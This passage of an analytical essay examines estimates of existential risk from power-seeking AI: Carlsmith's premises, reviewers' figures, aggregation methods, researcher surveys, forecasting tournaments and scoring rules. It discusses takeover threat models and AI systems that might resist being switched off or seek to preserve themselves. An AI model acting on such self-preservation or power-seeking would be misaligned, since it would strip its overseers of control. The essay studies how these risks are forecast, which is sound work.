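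Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers for their own estimates. *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects estimates from twelve of them, half of whom gave 2% or less. The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest, 0.00002%, or one in five million. Soares gave the highest, over 77%, which is nearly four million times Thorstad's estimate. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, reported in the Alignment Newsletter that he had assigned probabilities to the premises without looking at Carlsmith's figures and got 3%, which he later revised to about 4%. Shah's result is close to Carlsmith's, but the reviews show that people who use the same steps can disagree about as much as people who state a p(doom) directly.

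### Steps to doom or steps to survival

The form of the question can decide the answer. If doom requires six steps and each has a probability of 80%, then

P(doom) = 0.8⁶ = 26%.

Six steps at 80% each have a combined probability of about 26%. That is P(doom) if catastrophe requires all six steps, but if survival requires them, P(doom) is 74%. A forecaster who assigns about 80% to any plausible step will therefore seem optimistic or pessimistic depending on which kind of list they are given.

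The forecaster Eli Lifland made a similar complaint in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He thought Carlsmith should have asked how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe was extremely unlikely, rather than how it might avoid one. He expected Carlsmith's framing to bias readers towards low estimates, and his own estimate was 30%. Soares, posting as So8res (2022), went further in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*. He wrote that most possible outcomes are ruinous and that survival requires "navigating a treacherous and narrow course", and he put the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%.

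A consistent forecaster would get the same answer from a list of steps to doom as from a list of ways to survive, because the chances of doom and survival must add up to 100%. When Carlsmith tested himself by rewriting his argument, a version with three steps to doom gave 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.2, again about 5%, and versions phrased as ways to be fine gave about a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe. He doubted that this removed much bias, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises. One reader of the forum post announcing the report, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, thought 95% confidence in avoiding disaster was too high, although it means the same as a 5% risk.

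Which list is appropriate depends partly on how many efforts must succeed to prevent catastrophe. One success is enough if a single worldwide ban would prevent it, but if any of twenty companies could build a system that takes over, all twenty have to be careful. If each company has a 95% chance of being careful, independently of the others, the chance that all twenty are careful is about 36%. Carlsmith's fourth premise covers all these companies at once, and a reader could easily give it a probability without considering how many there are.

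### The multiple-stage fallacy

Carlsmith credits Yudkowsky with the objection that splitting an argument into many steps produces misleadingly low probabilities. Yudkowsky called this the multiple-stage fallacy, and Soares and Kokotajlo both raised it in their reviews of Carlsmith's report.

In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. The blogger titotal recounts in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that Silver listed six stages Trump had to survive and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to 1.6%. Trump won the nomination, and titotal thinks Silver's most likely mistake was ignoring the connections between the stages.

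A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose half of all candidates are strong, with a 90% chance at every stage, and half are weak, with a 10% chance. The average chance at the first stage is 50%, as Silver assumed. But a candidate who passes it is probably strong, so the chance of passing the second is 82%. The chance of passing all six is

0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ = 27%,

about seventeen times Silver's product.

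Forecasters can easily make the same mistake with AI. Anyone estimating Carlsmith's fifth premise has to assume that misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage. In that world, companies and governments have probably ignored a series of warnings, so they are likely to be less competent than they seem today. A forecaster who assumes today's apparent competence will set the probability too low.

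Forecasters may also be reluctant to call any step nearly certain. A commenter on the reviews pointed out that someone could add dozens of true but trivial steps, such as that vacuum decay has not destroyed the universe. If forecasters gave ten such steps 99% each, the final estimate would fall by about a tenth. Leaving the steps out is equivalent to giving them 100%, and nobody would object to that.

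Some of the steps may also be unnecessary. Carlsmith accepted that people might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, and that the product of his probabilities is therefore a lower bound for catastrophes of this type.

The reviews contain some evidence of a downward bias. The researcher Ben Garfinkel was surprised when his answers multiplied to 0.4%, because he would have predicted a couple of percent. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the premises to superforecasters, who are people with top records in forecasting tournaments on checkable questions. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) reports that their median for the whole argument was 1%, while their medians for the separate premises multiply to about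 0.2%. (This last comparison is imperfect, because a product of medians need not equal the median of each person's product.)

All three gaps are in the direction Yudkowsky would expect. They show that people's answers were inconsistent, but not that the lower number was the wrong one. Garfinkel's estimate of a couple of percent could have been too high.

Carlsmith points out that some events do require many things to happen, and that compressing an argument into one or two premises can hide this. A story with ten steps, each 90% likely, sounds convincing throughout but has only a 35% chance of being true. He had some of this doubt about his own argument, which struck him as "a very specific way things could go".

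Adding the probabilities of separate routes can mislead as badly as multiplying the probabilities of steps. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a forum post by TFD, considers what happens when people list many routes to an event and slightly overestimate each one. If ten mutually exclusive routes to doom each have a true probability of 2%, the total is 20%. A forecaster who gives each route 5%, which hardly looks extreme, gets 50%. TFD notes that people seldom write out such a sum. They are more likely to call the case for doom "disjunctive", meaning that it could happen in many ways, and leave the reader to imagine a large total.

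### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, ask what would have to go right. They describe four possible layers of protection:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy humanity.
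- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any system that does have such goals.

Humanity survives if any one layer holds. To estimate P(doom), they take the layers in order and ask how likely each is to work if all the earlier ones have failed. They compare this to being stranded on an island that two boat companies might visit. What matters about the second company is the chance that it sends a boat if the first one doesn't. If s₁ to s₄ are these chances for the four layers, then

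P(doom) = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × (1 − s₃) × (1 − s₄).

| Chance that each layer works | P(doom) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 66% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 70% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 0.01% |

The three philosophers conclude that an optimist would have to be unreasonably confident in these stories to rule out a significant risk. The formula only partly supports this. If each of the four layers has a 50% chance of holding, the risk is 6%, but a 70% chance for each brings it below 1%, and 70% isn't outrageously confident. Their case is stronger if the layers tend to fail together. For example, rivalry between countries that prevents a ban might also lead them to skimp on oversight. If the first layer has a 70% chance of holding, and the chances for the next three fall to 50%, 40% and 20% as each earlier layer fails, P(doom) is 7%.

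The method has the same mathematical form as Carlsmith's. It requires four failures in a row for doom, where his requires six true premises, so the multiple-stage charge applies to it too. Adding a fifth layer would lower the number. Cappelen and colleagues also shift the burden of proof, because they want sceptics to explain how humanity will survive instead of only picking holes in stories of destruction. That may produce a better debate, but it has no bearing on how likely the catastrophe is.

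Their P(doom) is also hard to compare with Carlsmith's. It covers a few thousand years, and Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, interprets both premises of their argument as covering that period. They count near-extinction and a complete loss of human autonomy as doom, but not a world in which AI holds political power and lets people run their own lives.

### How should a forecaster average people who disagree?

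In 2022 Alex Bates surveyed a group of people about each step in a similar set and combined their answers into many synthetic forecasts, each with one answer per step. He was competing for a prize from the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that wanted to know whether its own estimates of AI risk were wrong. His headline figure for a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI was 1.6%, but a reader calculated that the ordinary average of the same forecasts was 9.65%, six times as high.

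The gap comes from the choice of average. Suppose Ann puts the risk at 0.1% and Ben puts it at 90%.

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (0.001 + 0.9) ÷ 2 | 45% |
| Geometric mean of probabilities | √(0.001 × 0.9) | 3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | odds of √(1/999 × 9) = 0.095, converted to a probability | 9% |

The geometric mean of probabilities can give chances of doom and survival that don't add up to 100%. For Ann and Ben, it gives a 3% chance of doom. Applied to their chances of survival, 99.9% and 10%, it gives 32%, which leaves 65% unaccounted for. The geometric mean of odds, which Bates used, avoids this problem and gives 9% for doom and 91% for survival.

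The geometric mean of odds also has the advantage that if new evidence doubles both Ann's odds and Ben's, their combined odds double too. This doesn't generally happen with the arithmetic mean of their probabilities. But if one person answers exactly 0%, the geometric result is zero unless someone else answers 100%.

The reader objected that Bates had described his forecasts as a spread of worlds we might live in. He reported a 33.2% chance of a world where the risk is below 1%, and a 7.6% chance of one where it is above 35%. The arithmetic mean is the correct way to average the risk across possible worlds. If a coin toss decides which of two urns you draw from, and one has 1 red ball in 1,000 while the other has 900 in 1,000, your chance of drawing red is 45%. You would lose money by betting as if it were 9%.

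Bates could answer that he had really collected opinions. The laws of probability don't determine how to combine the opinions of people who have seen much of the same evidence, and many forecasters use the geometric mean of odds to combine them. But then he can't also treat the spread of forecasts as a spread of possible worlds. If a third of the synthetic forecasts come out below 1%, that only shows how often the answers combine into a low number. It doesn't mean there is a one-in-three chance that we live in a safe world.

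Mixing different people's answers creates another problem. Suppose there are two steps, and an optimist gives 10% to each while a pessimist gives 90% to each. Multiplying each person's own answers gives 1% and 81%, with an arithmetic mean of 41%. If each synthetic forecast instead picks one of the two people's answers at random for each step, the mean falls to 25%, because half the forecasts combine one person's optimism with the other's pessimism.

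Bates cared less about the headline number than about the spread, and compared relying on an average to buying trousers with 1.97 legs. His critic agreed that the spread matters, but argued that a funder deciding how much to spend still needs one number, and that it should be the arithmetic mean.

### Errors in the inputs

Combining estimates cannot correct an error that they all share. The multi-step problem is one of eight sources of error that titotal lists, but most of the others affect each input before the inputs are multiplied.

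Some inputs are made up, and a guess at a small probability could be wrong by a factor of a million. Common knowledge doesn't limit the error as it does for a guess at Tanzania's population, which everyone knows is larger than a village's and smaller than a billion.

Data may not help much either. Researchers have records of over 13,000 terrorist attacks, and the number of deaths per attack follows a clear statistical pattern. titotal extended the pattern to an attack that kills everyone and got a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism within fifty years. He advised readers not to take this number seriously, since a slight curve in the trend would make it a thousand times smaller. Forecasters have far less data on deaths from AI.

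The wording of a question can affect the answer more than the evidence does. In a survey that titotal quotes, college graduates gave a median 2% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, the researchers first mentioned the odds of some rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million. Asking for a percentage probably pushes people towards numbers above 1%, and the lightning example towards tiny ones.

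Misplaced humility has a similar effect. Someone who knows nothing about volcanoes might think it modest to give Yellowstone a 5% chance of a giant eruption in the next fifty years, but the scientific estimate is about 0.007%. The same habit can push the product of Carlsmith's probabilities up or down, because it lowers the numbers for nearly certain steps, as in the multiple-stage fallacy, and raises them for nearly impossible ones. If Thorstad was right to give Carlsmith's third premise 0.1%, a cautious reader who gave it 5% would overstate the risk by a factor of fifty.

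Titotal also warns about ordinary biases. Films make some disasters easy to imagine, and researchers may want to believe that their work is saving humanity. People also copy each other, so one prominent thinker's 5% estimate can become the moderate position. Carlsmith admitted that the people he talked to most about AI risk were also the most worried about it.

When forecasters multiply the probabilities of the steps, they also multiply the errors in them. Suppose each of six steps has a true probability of 40%, so the product is 0.4%. A forecaster who halves every probability gets 0.006%, and one who doubles every probability gets 26%. Independent errors would partly cancel, but a tendency to optimism or pessimism would push all six estimates in the same direction.

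### Finding the disagreement

Splitting the argument into steps is more useful for comparing forecasters than for producing an overall estimate. The table shows four sets of probabilities for Carlsmith's premises, along with the overall estimates the forecasters stated.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 | Kokotajlo | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible | 65% | 80% | 77% | 75% |
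| 2. Incentives | 80% | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| 3. Alignment is harder | 40% | 58% | 75% | 0.1% |
| 4. Major damage | 65% | 25% | 90% | 30% |
| 5. Permanent loss of power | 40% | 5% | 95% | 0.5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | 98% |
| **Overall** | **5%** | **1%** | **65%** | **0.00002%** |

Although their overall estimate was only 1%, the superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, including whether AI would become powerful and hard to align. They were more optimistic about what would happen once misaligned systems were in use, so further proof that AI is advancing quickly would do little to narrow the gap between the estimates. Discussing how well companies and governments would respond to a serious accident would be more useful. The superforecasters also gave the sixth premise less than half the probability Carlsmith did, a disagreement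 he thought was largely philosophical.

Thorstad and Carlsmith nearly agree that APS systems will be feasible and that permanent loss of power would be catastrophic. Their overall estimates differ by a factor of over 200,000, mostly because they disagree about the third and fifth premises. Splitting the argument into steps lets them see which premises to discuss first.

The table doesn't show who is right, because no one has observed how often trillion-dollar AI accidents end in human disempowerment. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares praised the report as clear and well reasoned and agreed that the risk was at least 5%, but thought the number was "much too low".

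Assigning probabilities to the steps also can't show that they are the right steps. Soares merged the last several premises into one, and the philosopher Ben Levinstein wanted more attention to the possibility that people hand power to AI voluntarily. Carlsmith deliberately left out catastrophes in which AI empowers the wrong humans, so Ruth's total would omit her two largest risks, a permanent dictatorship and a comfortable plateau, however carefully she estimated his six premises.

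## What do surveys and forecasting tournaments show?

The estimates from Carlsmith's twelve reviewers differed by a factor of millions, but twelve people are too few to show what AI researchers or forecasters in general believe. Several organisations have asked much larger groups similar questions.

### What AI researchers answer

The longest-running survey of AI researchers began in 2016. AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, published the fourth round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. It sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

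The question closest to p(doom) asks how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It has no deadline. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18%. According to an article by the essayist Richard Hanania, a quarter of the answers were at or below 1% and a quarter were at or above 25%. Some answers reached 100%, which is why the mean is so much higher than the median.

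The median had been 5% a year earlier. It was also 5% in 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) explains that the question in those years was about the long-run effect of advanced AI being "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The mean rose only slightly, from 16.2% in 2023 to 18.3% in 2024, according to Kauk's *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), so the doubling of the median in a single year may exaggerate the rise in alarm.

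People tend to answer such questions with round numbers, so the median can jump from one round number to the next if a few people change their answers. In the 2024 survey, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. If two in every hundred respondents had switched from that group to an answer of 5%, the median would have fallen below 10% and the reported rise would have been much smaller.

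The researchers didn't agree about what to do either. Asked what pace of AI development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace than the present one and 34% a slower one. Their strongest worries were also about more ordinary harms than extinction. Portfolio reports that 83% thought the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. When a separate survey asked over 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, only 3% named existential risk. This is compatible with a median of 10%, since someone can give a risk a 10% chance and still worry more about something else.

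### Mass deaths and smaller disasters

A Forecasting Research Institute survey asked about deaths, which are easier to count than disempowerment. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, its panel estimated how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. According to Insider.gr, a Greek business site relaying a Bloomberg report, the median expert answered 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100, while the median superforecaster answered 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4%.

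None of these is a p(doom), since a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would leave about seven billion people alive.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also describes two imagined worlds in 2030, a slow one in which AI is a capable assistant to human workers and a rapid one in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert put the risk by 2100 at 2% in the slow world and 10% in the rapid one. Two experts could therefore agree on how dangerous each world would be but give very different overall estimates because one expects AI to improve faster.

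Superforecasters gave a higher probability than experts did to a smaller AI disaster. The institute asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave this 70%, the median expert 62%, and the median member of the public 35%. Dividing the 2050 estimates for mass death by these figures gives the chance that a world with such an event also has one that kills a tenth of humanity: 0.88 ÷ 70 = 1.3% for superforecasters and 2 ÷ 62 = 3.2% for experts. Medians don't divide exactly, so these results are only a guide. As with Carlsmith's premises, superforecasters expect harm but doubt that it will reach that scale. Some panel members wrote that early disasters would lead governments to impose protective rules.

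The results of *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which the research group MIT FutureTech published in June 2026, look more alarming, but the study used a low threshold for catastrophe. Its 272 experts assessed 24 risks and judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. According to IDM, an Australian trade publication, a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A million deaths is less than a hundredth of the number in the institute's question about mass death, and damage to privacy need not kill anyone.

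Even allowing for this, the two studies are hard to reconcile. The institute's experts gave a one-in-four chance that a disaster of the smaller kind, if it happens by 2050, will happen by 2031. This implies about a 16% chance (0.62 × 0.25) of any AI disaster that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion by 2031. The MIT experts gave each of 18 risks a chance above 10% by an earlier date. They may have expected a single disaster to count under several risks, or have been thinking mostly of damage to democracy and privacy, which the institute's question left out.

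The choice of experts may also have affected the ratings. The MIT study used the Delphi method, in which panel members answer anonymously, read each other's reasoning and then revise their answers. This limits the pressure to conform, but each expert rated only the risks they specialised in, and people who study cyberattacks may well have chosen the subject because it worried them. When all the experts could pick their top three concerns from the whole list, no more than 27% chose any one risk.

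### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* presents the results of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022. Experts and superforecasters estimated the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and diseases, and had to explain their estimates and try to persuade each other. Humanity counted as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left, so forecasters didn't have to argue about scenarios with a few survivors.

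The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Estimates also varied widely within each group. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and a quarter gave 0.25% or less. Three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less.

Months of argument did little to bring their estimates closer. Narayanan and Kapoor, in AI as Normal Technology, quote the tournament's report as saying that "few minds were changed", even among the most active participants and although the organisers paid people for persuading others. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' explanations and found only the kind of speculation anyone might offer, with no quantitative models of how powerful AI would lead to disaster. For example, one forecaster imagined an AI accidentally killing everyone by cooling the Earth because computers run faster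 in the cold.

Tournament participants also answered a question about the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, so their forecasts can be compared with those of the 2026 panel.

| Median estimate of mass death caused by AI | 2022 tournament | 2026 panel |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, by 2030 | 0.35% | 0.3% |
| Experts, by 2050 | 5% | 2% |
| Experts, by 2100 | 12% | 5% |
| Superforecasters, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
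| Superforecasters, by 2050 | 0.73% | 0.88% |
| Superforecasters, by 2100 | 2.13% | 2.4% |

Over four years, the gap between experts' and superforecasters' estimates for 2100 narrowed from nearly sixfold to about twofold, mostly because the experts' estimate fell by more than half. The fall is surprising because AI became far more capable over the same period. Experts may have become more confident that people can control AI, but the fall may also just reflect who took part, since the institute assembled the expert group separately each time.

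### What the two sides disagreed about

The Forecasting Research Institute followed the tournament with a smaller project, in which 22 people who disagreed about AI risk worked together to find out why. The median probability they gave for AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% among the concerned participants, who were experts, and 0.12% among the sceptics, who were mainly superforecasters.

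For this project, an existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse without recovery, such as world output staying below $1 trillion a year for a million years. An AI taking permanent control would not have counted if some humans survived and the economy boomed. The institute therefore also asked about the chance that more than 60% of humans die within a five-year period before 2100. The two sides were still far apart, with the concerned side giving 32% and the sceptics 1%, although the sceptics' estimate was about eight times their estimate for existential catastrophe.

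Neither side moved much towards the other. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates during the project, and three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found would be expected to narrow the twenty-point gap by only about one percentage point.

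The two sides agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned side a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon disaster might come.

The two sides also started from different parts of history. The sceptics began with the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned side with what happened to other large animals when humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on their continents. This is again the problem of choosing a reference class, which the 22 participants couldn't solve despite having plenty of time and goodwill.

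### Does knowing the arguments make people worry?

Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that the least concerned were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts such as instrumental convergence. The sceptics may therefore not know enough about AI safety.

Field measured concern by asking people to rate their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5. For the statement that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, the average was 3.57 among people in industry, 3.27 among academics and 1.57 among safety researchers. The answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a tool tended to think that someone could always switch it off and that it would have no goals of its own, while those who saw it as an agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

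One explanation is that people gain insight from the concepts. Someone who has never considered why a machine might resist being switched off will assume that this is easy, and may become worried after learning the argument. Field favours this view and recommends that communication about AI safety begin by explaining the concepts.

The other explanation is selection. People who already fear AI have more reason to learn the vocabulary of AI safety and look for work in the field. Similarly, theologians probably know the arguments for God's existence better than other people do and are more likely to believe in God, but many believed before they studied theology. Safety researchers made up only 9% of Field's sample, or about ten people, and most came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge.

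The most concerned participants were, however, slightly less familiar with concepts from ordinary machine learning. A sceptic who concluded from this that people worry less once they understand how the systems work would be making an inference as weak as the first one.

The tournament provides some evidence against the simplest version of the insight explanation. Its superforecasters spent months exchanging arguments with experts, and the sceptics in the follow-up discussed those arguments again with people who believed them, yet their estimates stayed low. They may not have fully understood the arguments, however. Researchers could test the explanation better by following a group of students from before their first course on AI safety until a few years afterwards, including those who dropped out.

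### How wording changes the answer

AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes four differently worded questions about extinction in the 2023 survey. Three had a median answer of 5%. The fourth, which asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI systems, had a median of 10%.

Respondents rated extinction from losing control of AI as more likely than extinction from AI in general, which is impossible because the first is only one way the second could happen. Different respondents saw each version of the question, so no individual necessarily gave inconsistent answers, but both groups were drawn from the same pool. Naming a cause probably raised the estimates by making the outcome easier to imagine. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found the same effect among professional forecasters in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States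 and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another group gave a higher estimate for the chance that this would happen and the Soviet Union would also invade Poland.

The size of the wording effect is uncertain, because medians of 5% and 10% could again result from a small difference in the underlying answers. In the 2024 survey, the mean for the general question was almost identical to the mean for three versions combined. Wording had a larger effect on predicted dates. The same researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked about the automation of every occupation, they gave a 50% chance by 2098.

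The largest known effect comes from the format in which people are asked to answer. In the survey of college graduates that titotal quotes, asking for odds and mentioning rare events lowered the estimates for both AI and extinction from any cause. The estimate for extinction from any cause fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. Neither number deserves much trust. Few people have a settled opinion about the chance of human extinction, so they may take the scale as a hint about what a sensible answer is.

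A Forecasting Research Institute staff member suggested that the effect might matter less for experts. The tournament offers some support for this among superforecasters, who answered in percentages and still put mass death from AI by 2030 at 0.01%. The percentage format therefore didn't keep their answers above 1%. The same may not be true of AI researchers, who may never have estimated the chance of a rare event before.

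### Who answers, and whom they copy

A reader who commented on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, objected that only 15% of the people invited to the 2023 survey had responded. Researchers who think AI risk is silly might not have opened the survey. The response rate fell to about 10% in the next round. At that rate, if 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 5%, if none of the nonrespondents would have done so, to about 95%, if all of them would have.

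Both extremes are absurd, and many people ignore surveys just because they are busy. The commenter accepted that the organisers had taken steps to reduce the problem, and Katja Grace, who leads the survey, wrote AI Impacts' list of answers because she thought critics underestimated the method. Still, the calculation shows that confidence in the 10% median depends on an assumption about thousands of researchers who did not reply. The survey probably also includes too few people from the leading AI companies, because it finds participants through venues where those companies publish less and less. Some people at these companies, like Hubinger, are very worried, and others have good commercial reasons not to be, so their absence could bias the result in either direction.

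Narayanan and Kapoor argue in AI as Normal Technology that people often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and that this belief makes it easier to think AI could end the world. They suspect forecasters of a similar bias, because the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement whose members often worry about existential risk.

But selection can also lower the estimates. People who think AI will probably kill everyone have a strong reason not to spend a career building it, and Coxon resigned partly over such fears. Those who stay have salaries and reputations that depend on the work being worthwhile. Superforecasters have consistently given lower figures than AI experts, so any bias towards worry in their community has not made them more worried than the experts.

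A low estimate may also assume that someone will act to reduce the risk. A reader commenting on Hanania's article pointed out that optimistic forecasters may expect governments to ban or restrict the technology. If so, citing their forecasts as evidence that no restrictions are needed would be a mistake, like cancelling a vaccination programme because doctors expect few cases of measles.

People also defer to each other, as Hinton does when he lowers his own estimate to allow for other people's views. This is reasonable for one person, but if everyone in a survey does it, the answers converge without anyone having learned more about AI, and the agreement looks like better evidence than it is. Tournaments can add to the problem when they reward people for predicting each other's forecasts, which organisers do because they can't wait until 2100 to score the answers. Narayanan and Kapoor warn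 that the medians published after the 2022 tournament give future participants an obvious number to aim for.

Language models' estimates vary much less than researchers' estimates. Kauk put the general question from the 2023 survey to 241 models from 33 developers. Their median was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers. The models mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Kauk concludes that the models are probably repeating what people have written and may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among humans. Half the models came out before March 2026, months before AI Impacts published its own median of 10%, so those models probably got the number from elsewhere. Someone who asks several chatbots will get much the same answer from each and could mistake the agreement for confirmation.

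### Does disagreement make the question meaningless?

About three-quarters of the respondents in the 2024 results gave a probability of at least 1%, a hundred times LeCun's upper limit. Hanania therefore slightly overstates the disagreement when he takes the results to mean that the field "can't agree on anything". But asking for percentages may have encouraged even this much agreement, and the middle half of the answers alone ranges from 1% to 25%.

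Part of the spread comes from unclear questions, but people also disagreed when the question was clear. The survey asked about "severe disempowerment", which could mean many things, and set no date. The tournament avoided both problems by defining extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100, and estimates still ranged from almost zero to over 12%.

A question can be meaningful and have a right answer even when experts disagree widely about it. In the 1860s the physicist Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was between 20 million and 400 million years old, and many geologists thought it was older. It is about 4.5 billion years old, but nobody could settle the matter before the discovery of radioactivity. Kelvin's case also shows that the right answer can lie well outside the range of expert estimates, so that range should not be treated as the range of possible answers.

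The disagreement shows that the present evidence isn't enough to make informed people agree on one number. They have read much of the same research and argued about it for months, but their estimates still differ by a factor of ten or more. The survey of AI researchers therefore doesn't give a government a reason to base a policy on 10% rather than 1% or 25%.

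## Can skill at forecasting catastrophe be tested?

If a government can't tell from the evidence whether the risk is 10%, 1% or 0.1%, it could find out which forecasters have the best record and use their estimate. People choose between weather forecasts this way without knowing any meteorology. This approach requires a fair way to grade probabilities and enough graded forecasts of events similar to the catastrophe in question.

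### Grading a probability

Nobody can call a single forecast of 70% right or wrong, because it allows for both outcomes. Forecasters therefore use scoring rules, formulas that grade probability forecasts against what happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives a 70% chance of rain scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25 every time.

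The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The same forecast of a 70% chance of rain scores ln 0.7 = −0.36 if it rains and ln 0.3 = −1.20 if it stays dry. Scores closer to zero are better.

Under both rules, a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes an event is 70% likely but says 90% to sound confident, her expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse than the 0.21 she could expect from saying 70%.

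The Brier and logarithmic scoring rules differ most when something happens that a forecaster gave a 0% chance. Her Brier score is 1, which is bad but can be offset by her other forecasts, but her logarithmic score is minus infinity, which no later success can make up for. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in AI as Normal Technology that this penalty gives unsure forecasters a reason to report the higher end of their range.

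Suppose a forecaster thinks it 90% likely that the chance of a disaster is 0.01%, and 10% likely that it is 10%. Her average is 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 10%, about 1%. Under either scoring rule, she expects the best score from saying 1%, although she thinks the chance is probably a hundred times smaller. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the median of her range, 0.01%, may be closer to what people mean by her "true belief". But 1% is the right number for anyone who has to bet on the disaster, for the same reason that 45% was right for the two urns, and the infinite penalty gives her no reason to go above it.

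### A hundred million forecasts

Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 1% and another at one in a million, and the first has the better track record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this is no reason to prefer the 1% estimate. They say the first forecaster might be slightly better on everyday questions but greatly exaggerate rare dangers, and that no scoring rule would reveal the exaggeration.

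They support this with a thought experiment about two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions. The true probabilities in each set are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them. F always states the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. The two critics calculate how many forecasts each would need to make for there to be a 95% chance that F had the better score.

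G's habit affects only 1 question in 100. On those questions F's average advantage in the logarithmic score is on the order of 0.01, so over all questions it is on the order of 0.01², or 0.0001. Chance makes scores vary from question to question with a variance of about 0.1, so an average over N questions has a standard deviation of about √(0.1 ÷ N). To detect F's advantage, this standard deviation must be well below 0.0001, which requires an N of around 1 ÷ 0.01⁴, or a hundred million. A person making one forecast a minute without stopping would need 190 years to make that many. F's advantage in the Brier score is even smaller, about 0.01³, which raises N to around 1 ÷ 0.01⁶, or a trillion.

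Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that systematic exaggeration of small risks is "simply empirically undetectable". They allow that readers could quibble with their assumptions, but their conclusion depends almost entirely on one of them, that F and G answer different questions. F could easily fall behind because his questions happened to have more surprising outcomes. Organisers of forecasting tournaments usually avoid this by giving everyone the same questions. F and G would then get identical scores on 99 questions out of 100, so luck on those questions would cancel out.

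Narayanan and Kapoor don't do the calculation for this case, and the one that follows is original here. Let ε be G's minimum of 1%, and consider only questions whose true probability p is below it, spread evenly from 0 to ε. F's expected lead on a question is

p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε)),

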